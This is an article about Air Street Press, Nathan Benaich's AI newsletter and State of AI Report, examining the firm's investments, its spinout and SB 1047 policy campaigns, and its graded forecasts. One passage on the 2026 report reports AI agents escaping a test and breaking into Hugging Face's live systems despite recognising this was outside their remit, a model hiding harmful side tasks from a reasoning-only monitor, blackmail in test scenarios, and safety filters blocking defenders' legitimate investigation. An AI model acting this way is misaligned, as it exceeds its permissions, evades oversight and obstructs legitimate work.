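# Air Street Press: Nathan Benaich's AI newsletter, essays and State of AI Report

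## How Nathan Benaich's newsletter became Air Street Press, 2015 to 2024

Air Street Press is a free website and mailing list about artificial intelligence. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in young AI companies in Europe and North America, owns and funds it. The firm's founder, Nathan Benaich, writes most of the publication with help from a small and changing staff. Its best-known parts are a monthly newsletter and the State of AI Report, a long slide deck that Benaich has published every year since 2018. Reletter's directory page *Air Street Press* listed 241 issues in the spring of 2026, all free.

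People read Air Street Press for news and opinion about an industry its owner invests in. How much that matters depends on what the firm owns and why it publishes.

### A biologist who became an investor

Benaich came to AI from cancer research. He earned his undergraduate degree at Williams College in Massachusetts and a doctorate in cancer biology at Cambridge, according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. During student summers at MIT, he saw Boston's laboratories produce one company after another. He later wrote on Air Street Press that almost no one he met at Cambridge had commercialised their research, and few had tried. He dropped a plan to become a physician-scientist and went into venture capital in 2013. His employers before Air Street included Playfair in London and Point Nine Capital in Berlin (Kahn, 2020, *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused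 venture capital*).

Benaich says he started the newsletter in 2015. In Martin's *Interview with Nathan Benaich, Air Street Capital* (2024), he said the first instalment was an unsolicited email to six friends. The annual report followed in 2018 and Air Street Capital in 2019, so the newsletter did not start out as advertising for the firm. But Benaich was already a professional investor when he sent that first email, and in the same year he argued for investing in AI in a TechCrunch essay.

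Other people have since shared the work. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning in Paris, co-produced six issues in 2022, according to Benaich's review of that year on Air Street Press. Corina Gurau, who had worked on self-driving cars at the British company Wayve, helped with the newsletter and the report in 2023. In August 2023 Benaich hired Alex Chalmers from Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy. Chalmers shared the newsletter's byline through 2024 and up to the issue of 2 February 2025. Benaich alone signed the issues from March, according to the archive of his *Guide to AI*.

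### One umbrella, several names

By the end of 2023 the firm was running a blog, a newsletter, an annual report, a policy campaign and a series of meet-ups, each with its own outlet. Early in 2024 it combined them as Air Street Press. In the launch post, the firm gave two reasons: readers were missing things, and maintaining the old blog's code had begun to take up time. The contents were company news from the firm and its investments, analysis of AI and of how to build AI companies, "European Dynamism" (essays on policy, many of them about defence), events, the State of AI Report and the newsletter.

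Subscribers receive all of this in one feed. Air Street Press' *Sitemap* for 2024 lists "The Case for Open Source AI" and "California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster" alongside "Our investment in Odyssey". It also lists "There is no scaling wall", a conversation with Eiso Kant of Poolside, an AI lab in which Air Street was one of the first investors. People disagreed in late 2024 about whether AI progress was hitting a wall, and Poolside's value depended a good deal on the answer.

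For most of its history the newsletter was called Guide to AI, or "Your guide to AI". The July 2025 issue went out under that title on the older mailing list, but the copy now on Air Street Press opens with a welcome to the "State of AI newsletter". By the time of its review of 2025, the firm was using the new name routinely. It also renamed back issues. The last issue of 2023 exists both as Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI December 2023* (2023) and as Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter December 2023* (2023), with the same opening text apart from the name. A "State of AI newsletter" dated before mid-2025 is probably a retitled Guide to AI. Under either name, the newsletter is separate from the annual State of AI Report.

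### Why a venture firm gives its writing away

A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and waits for them to be sold or to list on a stock exchange. It earns a yearly fee, usually around 2% of the fund, and a share of the profits, usually around 20%, though Air Street's terms may differ. On those terms, a $232 million fund, the size of Air Street's latest, would yield about $4.6 million a year in fees. If the fund tripled its investors' money, the firm's share of the profits would be about $93 million, so most of its potential earnings depend on what others eventually pay for the companies.

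Air Street has to meet good founders before its rivals do. According to the annual review on Air Street Press, the firm closely reviewed 444 opportunities in 2023, and its new fund announced three initial investments. Benaich told Kahn that the job sometimes meant talking to academics who were only beginning to think about starting a company. A free newsletter full of research summaries is a cheap way to become known to them. When Benaich announced the third fund on Air Street Press in March 2026, he expected to know many of the teams already through the firm's network and events.

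Benaich calls all this "building in public". In the launch post, he uses the phrase for sharing views on the field, passing on good practice, organising meet-ups and campaigning for policy changes. He told Martin that anyone who wants to be part of the AI community has to contribute to it, and that years of reading papers help an investor judge ideas. Both motives are believable and compatible with the commercial one.

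The overlap is clearest in policy. In the 2023 review, Benaich described hiring Chalmers as a response to a world in which "regulations could overhaul business as usual". Chalmers was responsible for policy and strategic communications for Air Street and the companies in which it holds stakes. Chalmers, who co-wrote the newsletter in 2024, was therefore also responsible for presenting the firm's investments favorably to governments and the public.

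### Spinout.fyi, the first campaign

The firm's first policy effort, which predates Air Street Press, was about spinouts (companies formed to commercialise university research), not AI regulation. An academic reports an invention to the university, whose technology transfer office may patent it and then license it to a new company in return for shares, royalties on sales, or both. Investors dislike large university stakes, because founders left with too little of the company have less reason to stay.

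In May 2021, Benaich published an essay and a *Financial Times* op-ed calling for a new "playbook", and began collecting deal terms from university spinout founders through his site Spinout.fyi. A year later, *The open database for university spinouts* (Benaich, 2022) released the first data, which were the raw answers from 143 spinouts at 71 universities. British universities took an average stake of 19.8%, compared with 7.3% for universities elsewhere in Europe and 5.9% for American ones. Individual stakes ranged from zero to 70%. Two thirds of the deals took more than six months and 27% took more than a year, while a typical startup seed round takes about three months. Founders rated the process 4.6 out of 10. Almost a third of the companies no longer depended on the intellectual property they had started with.

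The sample was weak. Founders volunteered their answers, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and only about eight of the 71 universities (11%) were American. Benaich recalls that senior administrators and the Russell Group, which represents Britain's large research universities, denounced the work in national newspapers. Critics also suspected that investors wanted the universities' shares for themselves. Spinout.fyi's *The open database for university spinouts* replied that there was "no connection" between founders getting more equity and investors benefiting. This overstates the case. Giving founders a larger share does not automatically enlarge the investor's, but the same reply argued that a small stake in a company likely to succeed is better than a large one in a company likely to fail, and investors in spinouts also gain when the companies are more likely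 to succeed.

In March 2023 the government announced a review. Science|Business' *UK universities to take lower stakes in spin-outs following independent review* (2023) attributed it to lobbying by a small, vocal group of investors and founders led by Benaich. Irene Tracey, vice-chancellor of Oxford, and Andrew Williamson, managing partner of the venture firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, carried out the review. Their report, the UK Government's *Independent Review of University Spin-out Companies* (2023), drew on a much bigger survey, which had 620 valid responses but again was not a random sample.

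The evidence supported several of Benaich's complaints. Founders reported that universities first asked for an average of 34% of the company, and 29% of those who answered said the university first asked for at least half. Only 39% thought the university had given them a fair deal, and 43% thought it had not. The average deal took 11 months. Even the 19.8% figure looks sound, since other data cited in the review showed the average British stake falling from about 25% to about 18% over ten years.

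The comparison with American universities held up less well. Tracey and Williamson concluded that, after allowing for royalties and dilution, terms at a growing number of British universities were already comparable to those at leading American ones. Dilution happens when a company issues new shares and an existing shareholder's percentage falls. A university that starts with 10% and no protection against dilution drops to about 5.6% after two funding rounds that each give new investors a quarter of the company, while a university with a protected 5% keeps 5%. Spinout.fyi's headline comparison used only opening percentages, which can make two similar deals look very different.

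The recommendations still gave Benaich much of what he had asked for:

- lower university stakes, with 10% or less as the norm for software companies
- a shared template for the terms of a deal
- approval by trusted individuals, in place of committees that seldom meet
- a split among founders that rewards those who do the work of building the company
- a national register of spinouts and more published deal terms
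- more public money for testing an idea before a company forms

The government accepted every recommendation in Tracey and Williamson (2023), according to the review's official page. Air Street titled its own account "UK Government to adopt Air Street's spinout reforms", as listed in Air Street Press' *Sitemap* for 2023, which overstates its role. The review's range for university stakes in life sciences spinouts, 10 to 25%, came from a guide that university technology transfer offices had written with investors and lawyers through a group called TenU. Science|Business called that guide the universities' trump card. The review also rejected a single cap on stakes and dismissed the idea that universities were getting rich from spinouts. Benaich wrote that he hoped few offices would push for the full 25%.

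Arguably, the campaign did a lot to bring the review about and supplied some of its agenda, while the universities wrote the most important numbers. Universities' stakes have kept falling. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts* (2026) put the average at 16%, a historic low, and credited the TenU guides. The register now exists.

### What the firm owns

Air Street's funds have grown quickly. The first closed at $17 million in October 2020 and planned to make 20 to 25 investments of about $700,000 each. The second, in September 2023, was $121,212,121. The third, in March 2026, was $232,323,232, with first cheques of up to $15 million and a few later ones of up to $25 million. Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026) called it the largest fund in Europe run by a solo general partner, meaning that Benaich alone makes the investment decisions.

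Some of the stakes belong to the firm's funds. Others are angel investments Benaich made with personal money or date from before Air Street. The table separates the two groups as Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* does, and places Wayve according to the 2022 review.

| Field | Air Street's funds | Benaich's angel and earlier stakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs and software | Black Forest Labs (image models), Poolside (coding models), Odyssey (interactive video) | Synthesia (video), ElevenLabs (voice), PolyAI (telephone agents) |
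| Robotics and driving | Sereact (warehouse robots) | Wayve (self-driving) |
| Biology and medicine | Profluent (protein design), Delfa (clinical trials), Hedera Dx (cancer blood tests) | Enveda (drugs from natural compounds) |
| Defence | Delian Alliance Industries (surveillance and strike systems), Polar Mist (unmanned vessels) | |
| Computing | | Crusoe and Lambda (data centres for AI) |

Elsewhere the firm is less careful to distinguish Benaich's personal stakes from the fund's. Air Street Capital's website lists Synthesia and ElevenLabs as examples of companies the firm has backed. The difference matters little to a reader worried about bias, since Benaich profits from both kinds of stake. The holdings also deal with one another. In 2025 Poolside bought Fern Labs, a maker of software agents, and Air Street had been a first investor in both.

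In September 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed £2 billion to British AI startups and named Air Street as one of five venture firms that would invest alongside it, but gave no sum for any of the five (NVIDIA, 2025). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, planned to back Wayve, Synthesia and PolyAI among others, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut* (2025). Benaich has stakes in all three.

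In Air Street Press' *It is time to swing big*, Benaich called NVIDIA "the defining company of the AI era" and pointed to the State of AI Reports, which had covered its role in depth since 2018. He held that opinion before the partnership, having told Martin eighteen months earlier that overturning NVIDIA's lead would be "a tall order". But since September 2025, he has been writing about NVIDIA as a partner of the company.

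### "Independent" and "not sponsored"

The website of Benaich's *State of AI Report* has a reference page for AI language models, last updated in July 2026, that calls the report the "most widely read and trusted independent annual report" on AI. The page defines independence narrowly, to mean that no AI vendor or lab sponsors the report. It also discloses that Air Street Capital is the publisher and describes the firm's business.

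Taken literally, the claim only rules out an AI company paying for the report. It doesn't cover Air Street's own shareholdings or the investors in its funds. The funds hold shares in AI labs, and a shareholder has, if anything, a stronger motive to want favorable coverage than a sponsor, whose money is spent whatever happens next. Investors in the first fund included Twitter and Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president at Google, whose research the report covers every year.

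None of this makes the report wrong. One flattering slide is unlikely to change the price of a private company, and Benaich has a reason to be accurate, because researchers who caught him using the report to promote his investments would stop reading it and might take their startups to other investors. His investments are more likely to affect which subjects get space and how promising AI looks overall. Readers can allow for that where they know the holdings, but some are undisclosed. Air Street Capital's website listed at least six of its second fund's investments as "Unannounced", including an American company in "frontier evals", the testing of the most advanced AI models.

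## The annual State of AI Report and its graded forecasts, 2018 to 2026

The first two editions of the State of AI Report came out in June, and every one since 2020 has come out in October. Each covers the past year in AI research, business, politics and, in recent editions, safety, and includes forecasts for the next twelve months. Benaich grades these forecasts in the following edition, whereas few people who comment on AI check their old forecasts.

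### How Benaich makes the report

Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, co-wrote the first five editions. In June 2023 the British government made him chair of its taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Benaich has been the only named author since the 2023 edition.

The early editions had chapters on research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. Later editions dropped the talent chapter and added one on safety. By Benaich's page counts, the deck had 156 pages in 2018, shrank to 114 at one point, reached 313 in 2025 and has 244 in the 2026 edition.

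The report has a very small staff for its length. For the 2026 edition, Benaich advertised for one remote research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for up to $3,000, or roughly $100 a day. The assistant was to do research, build charts and slides, check facts and coordinate outside peer review. Since the assistant would be checking some of their own slides, much of the independent checking would fall to the outside reviewers.

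In 2025 Benaich added a survey of more than 1,200 people who use AI. About 95% used it at work or at home, and 92% said it had made them more productive. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) described the respondents as highly educated and geographically concentrated, and warned that the survey did not measure adoption in the general population. One reader told the firm that nobody should draw any conclusions from the survey, because its construction and wording broke good practice for questionnaires. Air Street Press replied that it had wanted an informal snapshot of the community, and agreed that better construction would give better data. The reader was right about the 95%, which mostly reflects the fact that AI users are more likely to answer a survey about AI. The 2026 edition has no survey among its nine topics.

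The Compute Index, which Air Street launched with the 2022 edition, is more useful. Air Street produces it with the search company Zeta Alpha, which counts how many openly available AI papers mention each kind of chip. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projected 49,339 mentions for the year from counts up to 1 June, of which 44,715, or 91%, were of NVIDIA chips. A paper that used one chip counts as much as one that used ten thousand, and a paper that names no chip isn't counted. The largest AI companies also publish less and less of their best work. Mentions of Google's own chips fell by 7% even though Google is a leading developer, and Air Street concedes that the count is a poor guide to what happens inside closed labs.

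The index also counts the chips in large data centres, with separate totals for those running, being installed and merely announced. Of the roughly 2.07 million chips in NVIDIA's Grace-Blackwell line that the index tracked in July 2026, just under 5% were running. Figures for national supercomputers are exact, while those for private companies are estimates. A newer chart shows how much computing power AI labs have "contracted", measured in gigawatts of electricity. That label is too strong because, according to the notes in the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems come from a letter of intent, and most of the other figures are upper limits.

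### The edition of October 2026

Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, called the frontier "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which lab leads depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, while the best OpenAI and Google models each scored 53. Google came first on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored 46 on the index, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the report's slides.

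Benaich is most excited by research on AI that helps build AI. By Anthropic's internal measure, its Claude models led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work.

The main business story is inference, which means running a trained model. Benaich cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 92% a year. Spending has grown anyway, because agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) call a model repeatedly as they work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue from all products, including subscriptions, rose from about $30 billion in January to $105 billion by late summer.

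The politics chapter is about governments, especially the US government, deciding who may use the strongest models. Its main example is a US order in June that led Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers.

Benaich's biggest safety story is an accident that happened while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The agents reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 700 agents had joined in after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some recognised that the attack was outside their remit and took part anyway. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight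 model. Benaich concludes that defenders need reliable access to the strongest models, which seems fair.

The other safety findings are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hid harmful side tasks better than earlier models did when a monitor could read only its written reasoning, but almost never got past a monitor that could also see its actions. Anthropic cut blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19% by training a model on explanations of its principles and stories that illustrate them.

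The writing reflects Benaich's investments in places. The launch essay argues that robotics is nearing a breakthrough and names four companies in which Benaich discloses a stake. A few paragraphs later, it says that AI-discovered drugs are reaching "late-stage" trials and gives three examples. The third is an Enveda drug entering Phase 2b, a middle stage, and Benaich does not disclose his stake in Enveda there.

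An annual report also goes out of date fast. Benaich reported that AI had helped solve nine problems in an Epoch AI collection of open mathematical questions. Two days before the report came out, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Benaich also left open whether opposition to data centres would affect the November elections. Four weeks later, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (Political Wire, November 2026).

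### The forecast record

Under the State of AI Report's rules (2026), each forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and be checkable within about a year. The next edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition.

Some of the correct forecasts were very good. The October 2020 report forecast that attention-based networks, the design behind modern language models, would produce the best results in computer vision, and they soon did. It also correctly forecast that NVIDIA would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. In 2024 Benaich forecast that an open-source model would overtake OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released one about three months later.

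The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict hit rate, which counts only full hits, is 33/69, or 48%. The half-credit rate, which counts each partial as half a hit, is 39.5/69, or 57%.

| Edition | Pages | Hits | Partials | Misses | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 156 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2019 | 136 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
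| 2020 | 177 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2021 | 188 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 114 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2023 | 163 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2024 | 213 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2025 | 313 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |
| 2026 | 244 | open | open | open | |

The 2025 forecasts did worst by the strict measure, with two hits out of ten. Several of them had more than one condition. One required an AI-made film to win major praise from audiences and also provoke a backlash. The short film *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash, but Benaich found no broad acclaim and marked the forecast as a partial.

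Benaich's breakdown by topic covers only the forecasts from 2018 to 2024. With half credit, industry forecasts scored 75%, research 63%, hardware 44%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. Geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score to 63%. The pattern is plausible, since Benaich knows researchers and founders better than governments, but there are too few forecasts to establish it.

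### Are the grades fair?

The authors grade their own forecasts and advise readers to treat partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion", but the hits deserve more suspicion than the partials. The scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every verdict, and in at least six cases the reason doesn't support a full hit.

| Forecast, with the year the authors made it | Reason for the hit | What is missing |
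|---|---|---|
| The first 10-trillion-parameter model appears (2020) | Microsoft demonstrated training for models of up to 32 trillion | A trained model |
| A small model matches the best ImageNet score with 10 times fewer parameters (2021) | Google's MaxViT scored 89.53%, against 90.88% | The score, and half of the reduction |
| Transformer-based agents beat humans in rich game worlds (2021) | Two systems "make progress in this direction" | The win over humans |
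| Generative audio tools attract 100,000 developers (2022) | ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai each claim over a million users | A count of developers |
| An AI song reaches the Billboard top ten or Spotify's Top Hits (2023) | One song "already did this", and another reached number 27 in Germany | A new song on either chart |
| A large AI company acquires a maker of inference chips (2023) | OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money, and cloud companies were designing chips | An acquisition |

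ImageNet is a standard test of image recognition, and parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The record holder had 2.44 billion parameters and MaxViT had 475 million, about 5 times fewer. The authors said they graded the forecast as partial because MaxViT "almost matched" the record, which roughly fits their definition of a partial.

The State of AI Report promises never to edit a forecast's wording after publication, but according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 deck broadened the chip forecast to "acquires or builds". Benaich also has a personal stake in ElevenLabs, whose user count helped the audio forecast get graded as a hit.

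Regrading the ImageNet and 10-trillion-parameter forecasts as partials leaves 31 hits and 15 partials, which lowers the strict hit rate to 45% and the half-credit rate to 56%. Regrading all six forecasts as partials leaves 27 hits and 19 partials, and lowers the rates to 39% and 53%. This regrading is lenient, because the forecasts about the song and the chip company could reasonably count as misses.

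Both 2025 hits are also open to dispute. Benaich had forecast that a major AI lab would go back to releasing its best models openly to please the US administration. The first piece of evidence is a release by Poolside, in which Air Street was an early investor. None of the cited releases shows that the lab's motive was to please the administration. The other forecast was that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard, and one did, but only on Arena's web development ranking.

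The State of AI Report is strict about dates, though, when it grades its own forecasts. In 2018 it forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China. It marked the forecast as a miss a year later and did not change the grade, even after chips had become central to the dispute.

### How hard were the forecasts?

The authors defend a hit rate of about half by arguing that most of their forecasts concern rare events, such as a particular deal collapsing, which would make a coin flip the wrong comparison. They add that anyone can score well by forecasting that nothing unusual will happen, but that readers learn nothing from such forecasts.

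Some of their correct forecasts are of that kind. In 2019 they forecast that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million by their count. Later they forecast that NVIDIA's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, and that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments.

Reviewers have also found the forecasts easy. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reviewed the 2025 edition in *The Year AI Went Industrial* and wrote that its forecasts "mostly seem like matters of course". It gave three examples: AI agents making over 5% of a large retailer's online sales, a popular film made with AI, and data centres swaying elections. A year later, Benaich graded the first a miss and the other two partials. These grades support the rare-events defence more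 than the criticism.

One review can't settle the question for 69 forecasts, but probabilities that informed outsiders recorded before anyone knew the outcomes could settle it. The sum of those probabilities is the number of hits the outsiders expected. If they had given the forecasts an average chance of 20%, they would have expected about 14 hits, and even the regraded 27 would be impressive. At an average of 45%, they would have expected 31, and Benaich's record would be ordinary.

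Other forecasters already work this way. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, which it did. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Numbers like these also show how far off a forecast was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of rapid AI progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

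Readers can already vote on open forecasts on the report's website. If Benaich recorded those votes at an early date and published them beside the verdicts, they would provide a rough baseline, though the report's readers are hardly independent of it.

### The nine forecasts for 2027

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, rated how easily someone could grade each of the new forecasts. Public documents should settle four of them:

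- Visa or Mastercard introduces a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents.
- A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal share price move on similar orders from retail investors' agents.
- A US state requires businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents.
- American AI labs launch products that help others defend against attacks by frontier AI.

The last of these doesn't look like a rare event. Benaich's comment on it is "I don't see any other way around this."

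Benaich might have to mark two more forecasts wrong even if they come true, because a company could hide what happened. One is that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights (the trained parameters) of a leading lab's closed model. The other is that an agent will copy itself elsewhere and keep running after the original is shut down.

Two more forecasts are hard to measure. In one, an agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. In the other, an autonomous team of AI systems beats human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. Neither forecast has a specified test or judge, so a company's announcement about its own product might be enough to count as success.

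The ninth forecast reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the work people can. Benaich gives no definition or threshold, and Lee rates the forecast as ungradable. By contrast, LEAP, an expert panel, defined AGI before forecasting a date. Its definition was AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a human. The panel's median date was 2050.

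Lee also offers the defence that the forecast may be more a declaration than a measurement, and that because nobody agrees on what AGI is, choosing a definition largely decides the answer. That would be fine for a slogan, but Benaich has put this forecast on the scorecard with the other eight. The best reply is on the authors' own accuracy page: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." The deadline is also unclear, because if the next edition appears in October 2027 as usual, Benaich will have to grade "AGI 2027" with almost three months of the year left.

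## Policy essays on California, Britain and Europe, 2024 to 2026

Air Street has opposed a bill in California, advised the British government and warned Europe about its dependence on American AI. Nobody grades the firm's policy essays the way Benaich grades his forecasts, but enough has happened since 2024 to check several of them.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties and liability on developers of the largest AI models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* called the bill badly drafted and criticized the text as it stood before June 2024.

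Air Street objected partly to which models the bill covered. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and to any model likely to have "similar or greater performance". Air Street replied that computing power and performance are different things. If a company spent 10^26 operations and got a mediocre model, much cheaper models of the same quality might fall under the law. Air Street imagined a big company doing this on purpose to catch its competitors, which seems far-fetched. A more ordinary problem with the clause was that developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computing power, so the law would have reached smaller and smaller companies.

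Air Street also objected that developers would be liable when other people misused their models. Developers would have to prove that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage. Air Street argued that search engines and well-stocked libraries would struggle to pass that test. The liability most threatened open-weight models, because developers can't recall downloaded copies.

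Most of the essay criticizes and advises the bill's other opponents. Many of them blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that big technology companies were encouraging expensive rules to crush smaller rivals. Air Street told them to drop this argument because it takes too long to explain, insults the officials they needed to persuade, and didn't fit SB 1047, which the big companies had not lobbied for. Air Street also doubted the popular argument that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone, pointing out that governments already regulate radio frequencies, engines and encryption. It wanted opponents to assume good faith, answer the best safety research, collect examples from startups and spend less time on X. Above all, it wanted them to offer alternatives, because legislators prefer doing something to doing nothing.

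Air Street spent one sentence on its own alternatives, proposing more capable regulators, clearer liability law, and a focus on high-risk uses that existing rules cover badly. One reader complained in the comments that the firm had neither admitted anything good about the bill nor presented alternatives, which was only slightly unfair.

Supporters thought the bill required very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis, said the risk assessments resembled ones developers already claimed to carry out. It also quoted a warning that regulation would come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. In August, four professors called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's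 AI bill* (2024) reported that employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling testing for severe harms "feasible and appropriate". That is a decent answer to Air Street's claim that nobody could quantify such risks, since some signatories worked at the companies that would have to run the tests.

Wiener also amended the bill, and the changes met most of Air Street's objections. The table is based on MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* for the June amendments and Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the August ones. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

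| Air Street's objection | Amendments | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers cheap models that perform well | June: removed the performance clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million | Thresholds for cost and computing power |
| Developers must prove a negative | June: "reasonable assurance". August: "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases | Duties to test, and to write and publish a safety plan |
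| Developers are liable for other people's misuse | August: only for harm they "caused or materially enabled", with fines only after harm or an imminent risk | Liability for carelessness that makes a real contribution to the harm |
| The bill damages open-weight models | June: no duty to shut down openly released copies. August: no duties for anyone who spends under $10 million adapting a model | The original developer's responsibility for cheap adaptations |

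Air Street's strongest remaining objection concerned open-weight models, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supplied the evidence for it. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while further training on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. A stranger could therefore remove an open model's safeguards for very little money, and the original developer might be held responsible for the result. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety in that situation.

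In reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, pointed out in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the final text no longer required a guarantee and that victims could already sue a careless developer under existing law. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, still asked for a veto.

The $100 million minimum also had a drawback. thezvi was confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than that by 2027, so some models would be exempt from the law even though they had passed the computing threshold.

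The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, after lobbying so heavy that Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill "had created its own weather system", according to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*. Newsom vetoed it in September, complaining in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener had narrowed the bill to expensive models partly to satisfy critics like Air Street.

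In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) urged supporters to learn from the defeat. The state laws since then are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's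 "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

Air Street forecast well when it told its allies that they could soften AI safety regulation but never stop all of it. It had also feared that other places would copy California. Two states have passed similar laws, though milder than the one Air Street opposed.

### Britain's AI plan

Later in 2024, Air Street proposed its own policies for Britain. The government had asked Matt Clifford, chair of its research agency ARIA, to plan how the country could benefit from AI. Alex Chalmers attended a roundtable at 10 Downing Street, and the firm then published its advice to Clifford on Air Street Press as *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*.

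The main proposal was that government should buy from startups and stop investing directly in those that have raised a Series A, usually the first large funding round. Air Street noted that public spending was about 45% of GDP, but that exaggerates the opportunity because much of the money goes on pensions, benefits and salaries. The proposed buying method is sensible, though. Companies would test early products against each other in rounds, the government would pay them according to how far they got, and the winner would receive a multi-year contract instead of another pilot.

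Air Street wanted to reopen the argument over university spinouts, which it had partly lost in 2023. It proposed that universities take 1 to 5% of a company, a lower range than the government's review had recommended. For a drug molecule or medical device, a university could choose a 1% royalty on sales instead. Another option was 1% of the price when the company was sold or listed, plus £20,000 per patent. Air Street wanted these terms to be compulsory, with funding cuts for universities that refused.

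It also asked that small new venture funds be able to get 20% of their capital from public money within six months, and that solo general partners, who were ineligible at the time, be able to apply. British funds spent about £100,000 a year on regulatory compliance, according to the submission, compared with $30,000 in America. At a typical 2% fee, a fund the size of Air Street's first, $17 million, earns about $340,000 a year, so compliance would take more than a third of its fees. For the firm's latest fund, the same cost would be about 3% of fees.

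Air Street also proposed a stranger idea, a state follow-on fund. Early investors often have the right to buy enough new shares in later rounds to keep their percentage, but small funds can't always afford to. Under its plan, the government would put up the money whenever a top American venture firm led the round, and give the small fund's manager a share of the profit. The manager would put in no new money, and taxpayers would bear any losses. The government "wouldn't talk to the company or run additional due diligence".

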